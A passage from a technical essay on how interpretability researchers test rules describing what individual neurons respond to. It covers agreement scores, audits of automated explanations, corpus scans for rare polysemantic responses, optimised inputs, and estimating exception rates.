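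To build the rule, their program finds the most activating token in each excerpt and trims the text before it, keeping the shortest stretch that preserves at least half of the activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time to see which ones matter. A second language model proposes substitutes for the important tokens, and the program keeps those that still activate the neuron at least half as strongly. The program combines the results into a graph of activating tokens and the contexts they require, and this graph can predict activations on new text.

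Mean F1 fell from 0.68 in the first layer (layer 0) to 0.37 in the last (layer 5). Precision fell from 0.67 to 0.38 and recall from 0.84 to 0.68. (The paper describes these statistics as covering only tokens on which the neuron fired, but that would make precision 1. They probably exclude only the tokens on which the neuron was correctly predicted not to fire.) A table of every token that had activated the neuron, without context, had higher recall but much lower precision. A table of exact six-token sequences had a precision of 0.97 in layer 0 but a recall of only 0.13. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline in later layers to neurons that respond to more abstract concepts, which ten excerpts cannot fully cover.

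Keeping the two halves separate prevents the rule from scoring well just by memorising the test examples. It doesn't help with a feature that activates the neuron too weakly to reach the top 20, because that feature is missing from both halves. The method can represent unrelated features that do reach the top 20, and one of the graphs has separate parts for phrases in three languages. Rare features that activate the neuron very strongly cause a different problem, because Foote and colleagues count a neuron as firing only when it exceeds half of its highest activation anywhere in the training data. If a rare feature activates a neuron ten times as strongly as the neuron's usual phrase does, the neuron no longer counts as firing on that phrase.

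The model in this experiment also has an activation function designed to reduce polysemanticity, so Foote and colleagues expect the method to capture less of a neuron's behaviour in more typical models.

The best-known automated score tests explanations on a mixture of strong and random excerpts. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, call this the most widespread type of automated evaluation and list eleven studies that use it. Few explanations score 0.8 or higher. Feldhus and Kopf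 report about 1,000 and Huang and colleagues report 1,700, either of which is less than 1 percent of the neurons.

### An audit of high-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8. They looked for false predictions by asking GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation, putting each one into a sentence and checking whether the neuron fired. They looked for missed firings by searching a large body of text for passages that made the neuron fire and asking GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 percent valid, and removed incorrect or ambiguous ones.

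Precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Even for these unusually good explanations, the neuron failed to activate on more than a third of the inputs that fit its explanation, and the explanation covered only half of the inputs that did activate it. Among the 300 explanations, F1 was almost unrelated to GPT-4's score, with a correlation of −0.1. Their scores were all similar, which makes a strong correlation less likely, but the result still shows that a score above 0.8 is a poor predictor of F1. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so some of the activations the explanations missed may have been weak.

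A better explanation could account for some of the missed firings without an unrelated feature. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 explanations by hand, and in at least 6 cases the neuron also fired on antonyms. For example, one explanation mentioned "below", and the neuron also fired on "above". A broader rule would cover both words. The neuron for "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tended not to fire on weekdays without "on" before them. A rule about what follows "on" might describe it better. But most missed firings were on inputs that had no clear relation to the explanation but formed coherent concepts of their own, as one would expect if the neurons are polysemantic.

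Huang and colleagues explain with a short calculation how an explanation can have a high score and still be wrong. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". A test reveals the mistake only if "2001" appears in it. If a fraction q of all excerpts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q.

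If q is 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding the mistake is 0.05 percent. The explanation will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though its precision is only 0.5 if "2000" and "2001" are equally common in the test.

This calculation covers false predictions, which Huang and colleagues call Type I errors. An unrelated feature causes Type II errors, in which the unit fires when the explanation doesn't predict it. Such a feature is just as unlikely to appear in the five random excerpts, but it can also appear in the top five because the unit fires on it. If its activations are the strongest, it may fill all five places. GPT-4 would then probably describe the rare feature and leave out the common one, because it writes its explanations from strongly activating text. If the rare feature's activations are weaker than those for the common pattern, only the random excerpts can reveal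 it, and the 5q estimate applies again.

Huang and colleagues chose the audit's inputs to find errors, so its precision and recall aren't rates in ordinary text. This helps when testing a rule, but it means a recall of 0.50 can't be converted into a number of exceptions per million windows.

### When the test contains too much of the feature

A test can also overstate how well a rule describes a unit if the rule's feature is overrepresented in the test data. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that detects the titles of scientific papers, and found one with an F1 above 0.95 on a labelled set of title and non-title tokens. When they counted the neuron's activations, paper titles accounted for less than half, and section titles made up the rest.

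Both results can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1.0 token in 10,000 belongs to a paper title and 1.2 in 10,000 to a section title, and that the neuron fires on all of them and nothing else. A balanced test might contain 1,000 paper-title tokens and 1,000 random tokens from outside paper titles. The random tokens include only 0.12 section-title tokens on average, so most such tests contain none and give an F1 of 1. In running text, paper titles account for 1.0 / 2.2, or 45 percent, of the neuron's activations.

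The exceptions here are common compared with the feature itself and rare only among all non-title tokens, from which the test draws its negative examples. The neuron isn't polysemantic in any interesting sense, since "titles" is a natural category that covers both kinds. But an unrelated feature would produce the same figures, so a researcher would have to look at the activations to tell the difference.

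Separate figures for precision and recall give some evidence of whether a neuron is polysemantic, but not conclusive evidence. Gurnee and colleagues found that all their neurons for compound words such as "social security" had higher recall than precision, by their definitions. They point out that this fits both a polysemantic neuron and one that represents a broader category. They also warn that random samples and summary statistics are unlikely to reveal sufficiently rare features.

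### Choosing a better score

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks for agreement scores. Both start with a unit's correct labels, which are 1 for every input with the unit's concept and 0 for every other input. The Missing Labels Test changes a random half of the 1s to 0s, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test changes random 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, to imitate one that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. To pass, it has to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of units. The researchers ran the tests on real units in vision and language models and on simulated units that fire on anything from half of all inputs to 1 in 10,000.

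Only five of the 18 scores passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity (correlation without subtracting the averages), intersection over union (H divided by H + F + M), and AUPRC, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds. Precision failed the Missing Labels Test, recall failed the Extra Labels Test, and accuracy failed both. Most of the failures occurred on concepts rare in the data, because correct silences then dominate the score.

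AUROC, which failed the Missing Labels Test, may barely drop when a unit also encodes a rare, unrelated feature. In the version that ranks inputs by activation, AUROC is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more than a random input without it. Only the order of the activations matters, so in the example with a million windows, the exception lowers AUROC by about one in a million even if the unit fires ten times as hard on it. Feldhus and Kopf list two 2025 studies that use AUROC to evaluate descriptions.

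Correlation passes both tests on a uniform sample, but it fails the Extra Labels Test when half of the inputs come from the unit's strongest activations, as in the GPT-4 score. Oikarinen and colleagues think this failure is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 for high-scoring explanations. The failure explains the precision of 0.64 better than the recall of 0.50. A score that doesn't penalize overly broad rules will miss false predictions, which lower precision. The missed firings, which lower recall, probably lie outside the top activations, and five random excerpts seldom include them. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that researchers can still oversample strong activations if they correct for it, for instance by weighting each input by the inverse of its chance of selection.

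A score can pass these checks and still barely change when a description omits a rare second feature. Oikarinen and colleagues note that one can model a polysemantic unit as firing on "A or B", so a description that mentions only A is too narrow. The Missing Labels Test imitates this fault by removing half of the labels, but the rule in the earlier example lacks only 1 in 1,001. With an exception of strength 1, F1 and correlation fall by 0.0005 and intersection over union by just under 0.001, so all three would fail a version of the test that removed so few labels and kept the same threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient.

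### Guarantees and the distribution behind them

Yan and colleagues ask how far a score on a test set can differ from the score on the whole distribution that the set comes from. They compare explaining a neuron to training a classifier in reverse: instead of fitting a network to a human concept, a researcher searches a list of concepts for the one that best fits a neuron. This lets them borrow results from the theory of machine learning. For a list of K concepts and n independent samples, the measured accuracy of every concept on the list is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

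√( ln(2K/δ) / 2n )

of its true accuracy. With 1,000 concepts, a million samples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.0023. The concept with the highest measured score is then at most twice that margin worse than the best one on the list.

The guarantee is valid, but its margin is far too wide to detect rare exceptions. For a single rule and a million samples, the margin is 0.0014, more than 400 times the 3/n bound for a test that finds no exceptions. Narrowing the margin to one in a million would take almost 2 trillion samples. If we measure the share of the unit's firings that the rule covers, only the firings count as samples. A million windows with 1,000 firings then give a margin of about 4 percentage points, while the exceptions in the example make up a tenth of a percentage point.

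In simulations with a concept that occurs once in 1,000 inputs, the estimate of accuracy converged fastest and AUROC was among the slowest. Accuracy's speed is a doubtful advantage, because it comes from the same true negatives that make accuracy fail both sanity checks.

The guarantee also depends on the list of candidate concepts. If the list contains A and B but not "A or B", the best available concept may be A, and the explanation can leave out B even though the theorem holds. More importantly, the guarantee applies only to the distribution the samples came from. Yan and colleagues, who worked only with vision models, imagine a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to represent cloudy areas in the lungs but actually responds to markings specific to a hospital. If the two always occur together in the test images, the neuron's score for lung opacity will be accurate for similar images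 but misleading for images from another hospital.

Yan and colleagues also measure how stable an explanation is by resampling the test set 100 times with replacement and explaining the neuron each time. The most frequent concepts form a candidate set with a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. The guarantee assumes that a single right concept is on the list and scores higher than every other by a fixed margin, which is questionable for a polysemantic unit. Resampling can show that an explanation depends on a few unusual images, but it can't add images missing from the original set. Feldhus and Kopf recommend stress tests with adversarial inputs or inputs from outside the usual distribution. These add new cases, but a clean result on them doesn't give an exception rate for ordinary inputs.

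## Large collections of text and images: rare responses found by scanning

A rare response hardly changes an agreement score, which summarizes thousands of comparisons in one number. Researchers can learn more by running the network on a very large collection of text or images and examining the inputs that activate a unit. Such scans have found responses that nobody would have thought to test for. The results depend on the collection's size and source, and on which activating inputs the researchers examine.

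### Neuron 70M.L1.N111

Neuron 70M.L1.N111 is in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model. This is the earliest layer whose neurons can respond to a combination of tokens. The neuron is one of the compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found by testing how well neurons separate a whole phrase, such as "prime factors", from phrases that contain only one of its words. Many neurons separated them almost perfectly.

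The test's negative examples are all near misses that share a word with the phrase, so it can't reveal a response to a phrase that contains neither word. Gurnee and colleagues also ran the model on 300 million tokens from the test portion of the Pile, the large mixed collection that supplied Pythia's training text. They found that these neurons also fire on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. N111 fired on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other phrases.

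In a run on 10 billion tokens from the training portion, however, 16 of the 20 strongest examples showed N111 firing on the "he" in German words that start with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). As Gurnee and colleagues point out, someone who looked only at the top 20 examples would miss the neuron's other responses.

The second run covered about 33 times as much text. If these German words occurred only 16 times in it, the lowest number that fits the list, a scan of 300 million tokens would contain 0.48 occurrences on average and would miss them completely about 62 percent of the time. The words may well be more common than that, because the list stops at 20, and the two portions of the Pile may contain different amounts of German. A longer scan is more likely to include a rare feature, but if that feature activates the neuron very strongly, it can fill the top of the list and hide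 everything else.

Several responses can appear in the same short list if they are about equally strong. For example, the three-language graph that Foote and colleagues built has disconnected parts for variations on the Dutch "de betrokken" ("the ... concerned"), the English "a fun, over the top" and the Swedish "kollegers berättigade" ("colleagues' justified"). The neuron responds to all three even though the model's activation function discourages polysemanticity. The phrases are not translations of one another and have no obvious common element. Their separation in the graph doesn't by itself prove that they are unrelated, because the graphs match exact tokens and would also separate two translations of one word.

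### One BERT neuron, several patterns

The top examples can also change with the source of the text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave 624,712 sentences to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They represented each sentence by a vector of 768 numbers from the last layer and called each coordinate a neuron.

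Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each corpus described. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with dates, such as "On 16 June 2006". In the novels, the top sentences described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

To see how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues prepared 25 sets of ten top sentences for neurons, 33 for random directions (mixtures of all 768 coordinates with random weights) and 29 sets of ten randomly chosen sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of those for random directions and 14 percent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across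 the four corpora.

The patterns found in a BERT neuron's top sentences are poor evidence that it encodes two or three features, because random directions produced patterns just as often. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. Each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could tell the corpora apart with high accuracy. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Annotators also see patterns that may not exist, and some do so much more readily than others. One recorded 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56.

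Some meanings held across corpora. The researchers divided the sentences of each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each common word appeared in each group. Within a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily with activation for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora, so most of these relationships depended on the corpus.

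This experiment is a weaker test of local rules than the scan of N111. The 768 numbers come from a special token that BERT adds to represent the whole sentence, so the "window" is the entire sentence and the activation doesn't indicate which words caused it. Also, no nonlinearity acts separately on each of these coordinates to make features line up with them, which fits the finding that neurons and random directions gave similar results. The BERT experiment is good evidence against relying on top examples from one corpus, but weak evidence about how many features share a neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues informally checked two earlier layers and believe the illusion occurs there too.

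### A curve detector at every level of activation

A list of only the strongest examples leaves out weak activations, even if it covers every corpus. Researchers avoided this problem when examining 3b:379, a curve detector in InceptionV1. The unit fires in about 11 percent of cases, and its activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger, so a random sample of images would contain almost no strong activations. One researcher therefore divided the activations into bands of width 100 and drew the same number of random images from each. Without seeing the activations, he sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves in the unit's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, and unrelated images.

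The categories separated cleanly by activation, and the strongest activations came reliably from curves. But the unit also fired on many images that the researcher had labelled unrelated. To find out why, the team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight into 3b:379, which gives each earlier unit's contribution to the activation before the ReLU. Visualising these contributions showed that many of the images contained faint curves the researcher had missed.

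The same technique guards against the opposite mistake. Many of the images that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so someone looking only at those images might have called it a clock detector. The contributions showed that it was responding to the curves.

Weak activations are much more common than strong ones, so the team also weighted each level of activation by its strength. Curves and imperfect curves then accounted for 55 percent of the unit's total activation. The remaining 45 percent is a lot for such a well-studied unit, though the team thought labelling errors and noisy images could explain it. They concluded that any second function would have to be rare, but their sample could easily have missed one. If a band contributed 50 images and every one showed a curve, the 3/n bound from the previous section would still allow up to 6 percent of that band's activations to have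 another cause.

### How to scan for exceptions

A researcher looking for exceptions should remove the inputs that satisfy the rule before ranking the rest. If a phrase occurs once in 1,000 windows and an unrelated feature occurs once in a million, ten million windows contain about 10,000 occurrences of the phrase and 10 exceptions. If both activate the unit equally strongly, 20 randomly chosen firings have only a 2 percent chance of including an exception. If the exceptions are half as strong, the top 20 will never include one. Once the researcher removes the windows that contain the phrase, all 10 exceptions move to the top of the list.

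A researcher can repeat this process. For N111, they would remove "prime factors", find the "Schönhe" words, remove those and rank again, until the remaining activations were too weak to matter. Spelling variants and near misses will take up much of the list unless the researcher groups examples by their last few tokens and reads one or two from each group. Grouping would also have reduced the 16 German examples to a single entry. Removal finds only inputs on which the unit fires when the rule predicts it won't. To find inputs on which the unit doesn't fire when the rule predicts it will, the researcher has to check the removed windows separately.

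The researcher should also draw examples from every level of activation, as in the study of 3b:379, to catch features that activate the unit only weakly.

Text that should not contain the rule's pattern is especially useful. For a neuron that appears to detect French, Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking through text that should contain little French and reading the examples that activate the neuron most strongly. Almost any strong activation there is worth examining. For a neuron that seems to detect "social security", German novels and program code might be suitable sources.

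Sentences need to be ranked by activation separately for each corpus. In the BERT experiment, the activation ranges of the top ten sentences overlapped in only 38 percent of comparisons between two corpora. In the other 62 percent, the top ten sentences from one corpus all had higher activations than any sentence from the other, so a combined top ten would have included none from the second.

The scanned text should also include the beginnings of documents. *Neurons in Large Language Models* describes neurons that fire only at the first few token positions of a text. A scan of passages cut from the middle of longer documents could miss such a response, however many tokens it covered.

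If a unit's examples differ between corpora, the difference may only reflect which examples the researcher happened to draw. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this for explanations of units in sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. They scored explanations on samples from the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code, and also on repeated samples from the same corpus. Under the correlation score from OpenAI's 2023 project, consistent differences between units accounted for essentially none of the variation across repeated samples. The ten best-explained units in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

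A unit may score differently on Wikipedia and program code because it responds differently to them. But the scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, and van der Ben and colleagues consider those two corpora too similar for that explanation. A sensible scan therefore includes at least two samples from each corpus, so that the researcher can compare differences between corpora with differences within one.

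### Scans of larger models

Recent scans cover larger models than the one containing N111, but they mostly look for neurons' common responses. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, studied neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, they ranked 512-token excerpts of English web text by the neuron's average activation. They then divided the top 1 percent into 1,000 equal slices and took one excerpt from each. A program sorted these excerpts into five groups by meaning, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro described each group.

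In its 2023 project, OpenAI described neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic". The new method produced descriptions of this neuron that included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. These descriptions don't prove that the neuron is polysemantic, because the method always makes five groups, even for a neuron with one feature. Kopf and colleagues therefore judge how polysemantic a neuron is by how similar its five descriptions are.

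They also tested whether text written to fit a description activates the neuron more than ordinary text does, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2 XL, the average description scored 0.65, compared with 0.52 when the researchers shuffled descriptions between neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average was only 0.52. The best of the five descriptions scored 0.71, but picking the best of five also raises the score of shuffled descriptions, which reached 0.65 that way in GPT-2 XL.

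The method covers a much wider range of activations than a top-20 list, but it can still miss rare features. Each of the 1,000 sampled excerpts represents one hundred-thousandth of the corpus. If a feature appears in one excerpt per million, the sample has only about a 10 percent chance of including it, even when the feature is strong enough to put the excerpt in the top 1 percent. A single strong activation may not be enough to do that, because excerpts are ranked by their average activation over 512 tokens. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one corpus may prevent them from finding patterns that are rare in it or absent from it.

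In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) combined web text with chatbot conversations. They had language models list every condition that might explain a neuron's strongest examples, then grouped similar conditions. Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 groups in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These aren't counts of unrelated features. For example, one neuron's groups are "contextual causation" and "prepositional usage", which could both describe a neuron that responds to phrases such as "because of".

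*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these scans. The researchers ran ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and searched for groups of neurons, rather than single ones, that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. One group promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Its influence passed the researchers' tests on 20,339 other prompts, of which 99.7 percent ended in "an". The remaining 0.3 percent, about 60 prompts, could reveal a second function.

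The search leaves out most rare responses. It records activations only at the last token of each prompt, and it links two neurons only if both rank among the five most influential in their layers on at least five of the same prompts. Requiring repetition makes sense for finding reusable parts of a model, but it removes the isolated cases that would be evidence against a local rule.

Newer architectures may have fewer polysemantic neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examined mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks. Their neurons were consistently less polysemantic than those of ordinary models, and the difference grew as the models used a smaller share of their subnetworks for each token. The evidence comes from classifiers trained to recognise chosen features, the general method that first identified the compound-word neurons.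 They can't detect a rare feature that nobody has labelled.

### One broader concept or two features?

An exception that looks unrelated may belong to a broader concept that also covers the usual inputs. The neuron that appears to detect French fires on tokens in French text, but Gurnee and colleagues found that it also fires in other languages on French names and on tokens strongly associated with France. "French or France" covers all these inputs and seems more natural than two unrelated features. Gurnee and colleagues consider the neuron monosemantic but say this is extremely difficult to prove. A proof would require deciding what counts as French and then searching billions of tokens for anything else that activates the neuron.

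A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* extends the objection with a hypothetical unit that responds more strongly when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. An observer might call the unit polysemantic, but someone who knew about entropy would see a single quantity. Shilov and colleagues cite a similar proposal by Nick Cammarata, that much apparent polysemanticity comes from networks generalising repeatedly across related patterns.

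In a later layer of InceptionV1, unit 4a:406 looked like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responded at two other angles. Photographs showed that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a sparse-autoencoder unit whose 45 stored examples consisted mostly of the English word "the". A check of the model's whole vocabulary found 22 other tokens that activated the unit, none of which appeared in those examples. Together with related forms in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, these tokens revealed a common pattern of words for location. Ait Hou and Hwa studied a similar case, word-form neurons. In GPT-2, 67.3 percent of these neurons respond to the form regardless of its meaning.

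But this objection is too easy to make, because any two responses fit the concept "A or B" and a vague enough concept fits almost anything. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) notes that judgements of polysemanticity depend on the inputs, the evaluation procedure and how finely meanings are divided. A broader concept is worth accepting only if it predicts responses that the researcher hadn't already seen.

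For the French neuron, the researcher could write down the rule "fires on words associated with France" and test it on new English text. The neuron should fire on "Marseille" and "baguette" but not on "Madrid" and "paella". Borrowed words such as "rendezvous" might produce intermediate activations, as imperfect curves do in 3b:379. If these predictions hold, the evidence favours one graded concept. If the neuron fires on French names but not on other words associated with France, a separate response to names becomes more likely.

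The objection is much harder to defend for N111, because a single concept would have to cover "prime factors", "International Coven" and the beginning of "Schönheit", and also predict which phrase will activate the neuron next. Without such a concept, it is reasonable to treat the responses as unrelated.

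## Constructed inputs: searching for windows that break the rule

A scan finds only the exceptions that its text or images happen to contain. Researchers can also construct inputs and search among them for one that makes the unit fire when the rule predicts silence. For a yes-or-no rule, this is an optimisation problem:

maximise a(x) over inputs x, subject to r(window of x) = 0.

Without the constraint, the search would usually return inputs that fit the rule. To look for the opposite failure, in which the unit does not activate on inputs that fit the rule, the researcher minimises a(x) subject to r = 1. If the rule predicts an activation strength, the researcher maximises the gap |a(x) − r(window)|.

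The constraint also has to exclude trivial variations. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, searched for short texts after which Pythia-12B would predict a chosen word. Without a constraint, the search often just repeated the word, so they rejected any text containing it in upper or lower case. The search for "dog" then produced texts containing "canine". For a "social security" neuron, a search that excluded only the exact phrase would probably return a capitalised or misspelled version first, and the researcher would have to exclude those too before finding anything unrelated.

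### Trying every window

If the window is short enough, a researcher can test every possible input. This works for first-layer Pythia neurons, which depend only on the current token because they run in parallel with attention, the part of the model that brings in information from earlier tokens. The researcher runs the model once on each token and removes the tokens that the rule covers. Any remaining token that activates the neuron is an exception. If none does, the rule has no exceptions, and this result needs no confidence bound.

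Trying all 2.5 billion two-token windows is feasible for a very small model. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each combination of three small transformers and eight kinds of text. Covering every three-token window would take about 29,000 times as many inputs as they ran for each combination.

Testing every input on a list gives a complete result only for that list. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) tried each of the 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary as a one-word text and recorded which one activated each of 924 neurons most. This covers all one-word texts, but the same words could produce quite different activations inside a sentence.

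### Optimising images

Images allow a more efficient search because pixel values can change by small amounts. A program starts from random noise and computes the gradient, which is the direction of pixel change that raises the activation fastest. It changes the image slightly in that direction and repeats.

A single run climbs to one peak, which may show only one of the features that activate a polysemantic unit. To find several, the researcher can optimise a set of images together and penalise them for resembling one another:

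maximise Σ a(x_i) − λ Σ similarity(x_i, x_j)

The second sum runs over all pairs of images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too small, the images may all show the same thing, and if it is too large, they may differ in ways that don't affect the unit's activation, such as background colour. For a unit like 4e:55, a good value of λ should produce some images with cat faces and others with car fronts.

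The rule's constraint is harder to apply to images than to text. A program can check whether a text contains "social security", but it needs a second network to check whether an image contains a cat. If the optimisation penalises that network's cat score, it may find an image that still shows a cat but gets a low score, so someone has to look at the results.

The search can also stall at the start, since a ReLU unit that outputs zero has a gradient of zero, which leaves the program no direction to follow. Elhage and colleagues had a similar problem when they attacked their toy models with gradients, because the ReLUs output zero 99 percent of the time. Optimising the unit's value before the ReLU avoids this for that unit, but inactive units in earlier layers can still block the gradient.

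Baeumel and colleagues point out that, in vision models, optimisation without a preference for natural-looking images produces adversarial examples. These inputs strongly affect a network for reasons a person can't see in them.

### Searching over tokens

Text is harder to optimise because a token can't change slightly. If a program optimises the vectors that represent words in the network, the result may not correspond to any word. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) instead represents each position as a set of weights, one for every word in the vocabulary. Random noise and a gradually falling temperature push almost all the weight at each position onto one word, so the search ends with real words.

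They tested the method on a small network trained on 566,435 image captions. The constructed five-word sequences activated neurons significantly more strongly than the best caption sequences did. For the neuron that predicts the word "race", the best caption fragment, "finish line at a horse", produced an activation of 9.45. The constructed sequence reached 13.32 and contained words for both horses and motorbikes, although the caption search had suggested only horse racing.

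This is a good example of a response that would be easy to miss in a small collection, but the two responses are related. The neuron predicts "race", and both kinds of words often come before that word. The sequence also contains both kinds, so the neuron's activation doesn't show how strongly it responds to motorbike words alone.

Baeumel and colleagues let their program combine BERT's whole vocabulary in any proportions at a single position, so the result no longer had to be a word. Across 924 neurons, the optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for each neuron's best real word. They conclude that single neurons don't encode words, though they acknowledge that the vectors may be adversarial.

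The adversarial reading seems at least as likely. The optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the nearest word, and for 99.7 percent of neurons the nearest word wasn't the one that activated the neuron most. No text can produce such a vector at BERT's input, so it can't be an exception to a rule about text. These neurons, like those in the earlier BERT experiment, have no nonlinearity of their own. The method did work on larger groups. When the researchers optimised jointly for 250 neurons that responded strongly to a particular word, the nearest word was that word in 67 percent of cases.

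Thompson and colleagues kept to real tokens and added a preference for plausible text. Their program maximises

activation − λ × average cross-entropy,

where cross-entropy measures how unlikely a language model finds each token. The search starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, each with its own value of λ. For every position in a prompt, the gradient suggests 512 replacement tokens. The program creates 32 variants of each prompt by changing one token at a time, then keeps the best variant for each λ. Over 300 rounds, it tries about 77,000 prompts.

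They ran this search 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, which responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The neuron also responded to the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", which a scan would need a lot of text to find. A broader rule about examples covers both. The search also combined several triggers in phrases such as "ie example, if", which produced strong activations but would rarely occur in ordinary text.

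The highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs, depending on the random starting prompts, so one failed search is weak evidence that no exception exists. The searches also did not exclude phrases about examples. Thompson and colleagues note that many other prompts activate the neuron up to about 5, and that phrases about examples dominate only above that level. A search that excluded them would have to look for unrelated features among those weaker activations.

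*ADAPT* (2026) tested four strengths of a similar penalty on implausible text when searching for prompts that activate learned features rather than neurons. Stronger penalties made the search less successful. Prompts with very high activations were overwhelmingly interpretable, but the connection was less clear at lower activations. It may therefore be better to search without the penalty and then check whether the result is plausible, a check that matters most for weak exceptions.

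### Counterexamples from generative models

A language model can also propose inputs. In their audit of OpenAI's explanations, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for phrases that fit each explanation, which tests whether the neuron fires on the inputs the explanation predicts. To look for an unrelated feature, a researcher would ask for texts that don't fit the rule but might still activate the unit, run the network on them, and give the language model the results so it can try again.

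The language model's proposals are all fluent and easy to understand, so this method avoids meaningless inputs. But the rule may not indicate which inputs would break it. The language model would probably suggest misspellings and translations for a rule about "for example", but nothing in a rule about "prime factors" would lead it to "International Coven". The method is therefore better at showing that a rule is too narrow than at finding an unrelated feature, unless the language model is also given some unexplained activations.

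Ji, Hu and colleagues (*Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, 2026) start from such activations in image classifiers. They take the 20 images that activate a neuron most, crop each to the region responsible for the activation, and group the crops by similarity. They use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to select two descriptions for each group from a fixed list. They then generate new images from each description and count how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99 percent of real images do.

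One neuron in a ResNet-18 classifier had two candidate descriptions. Pictures of a "curly dense coat" passed the threshold 98 percent of the time, and pictures of "small round beards" only 26 percent, so the method rejected the second description. In ResNet-50, a larger classifier, the average rate was 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for the best earlier method. Part of this improvement comes from discarding descriptions with below-average rates before computing the final average. Without the verification step, the average was 73 percent.

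The method tests descriptions of known responses and doesn't search for new ones. Since it starts from the top 20 images, it also misses weak responses. It could discard a real feature that the image generator draws badly. When Ji and colleagues tested a classifier trained on satellite images, which the generator reproduced poorly, the average rate fell to 75 percent.

### Estimating how often exceptions occur

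Finding one exception doesn't reveal how common such exceptions are. The quantity of interest is

Pr(a(x) > c and r(window of x) = 0),

where c is the activation that counts as firing and x comes from a specified distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton studied a similar problem, the probability that a language model ranks a particular token as the most likely next one. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

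Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by drawing inputs from a distribution in which the event is more common, then correcting for the change. If p(x) is an input's original probability and q(x) its new one, each input that produces the event counts as p(x)/q(x). If a trigger phrase normally occurs in one input per million and the new distribution includes it in half of all inputs, each input with the phrase counts as 0.000002. If half the sample produces the event, the average over the whole sample is 0.000001, the correct probability.

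Wu and Hilton used gradients to decide which tokens to make more common. One of their methods adjusts each position separately. Another changes a whole input step by step, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones. Like ordinary sampling, both return zero if they find no input that produces the event.

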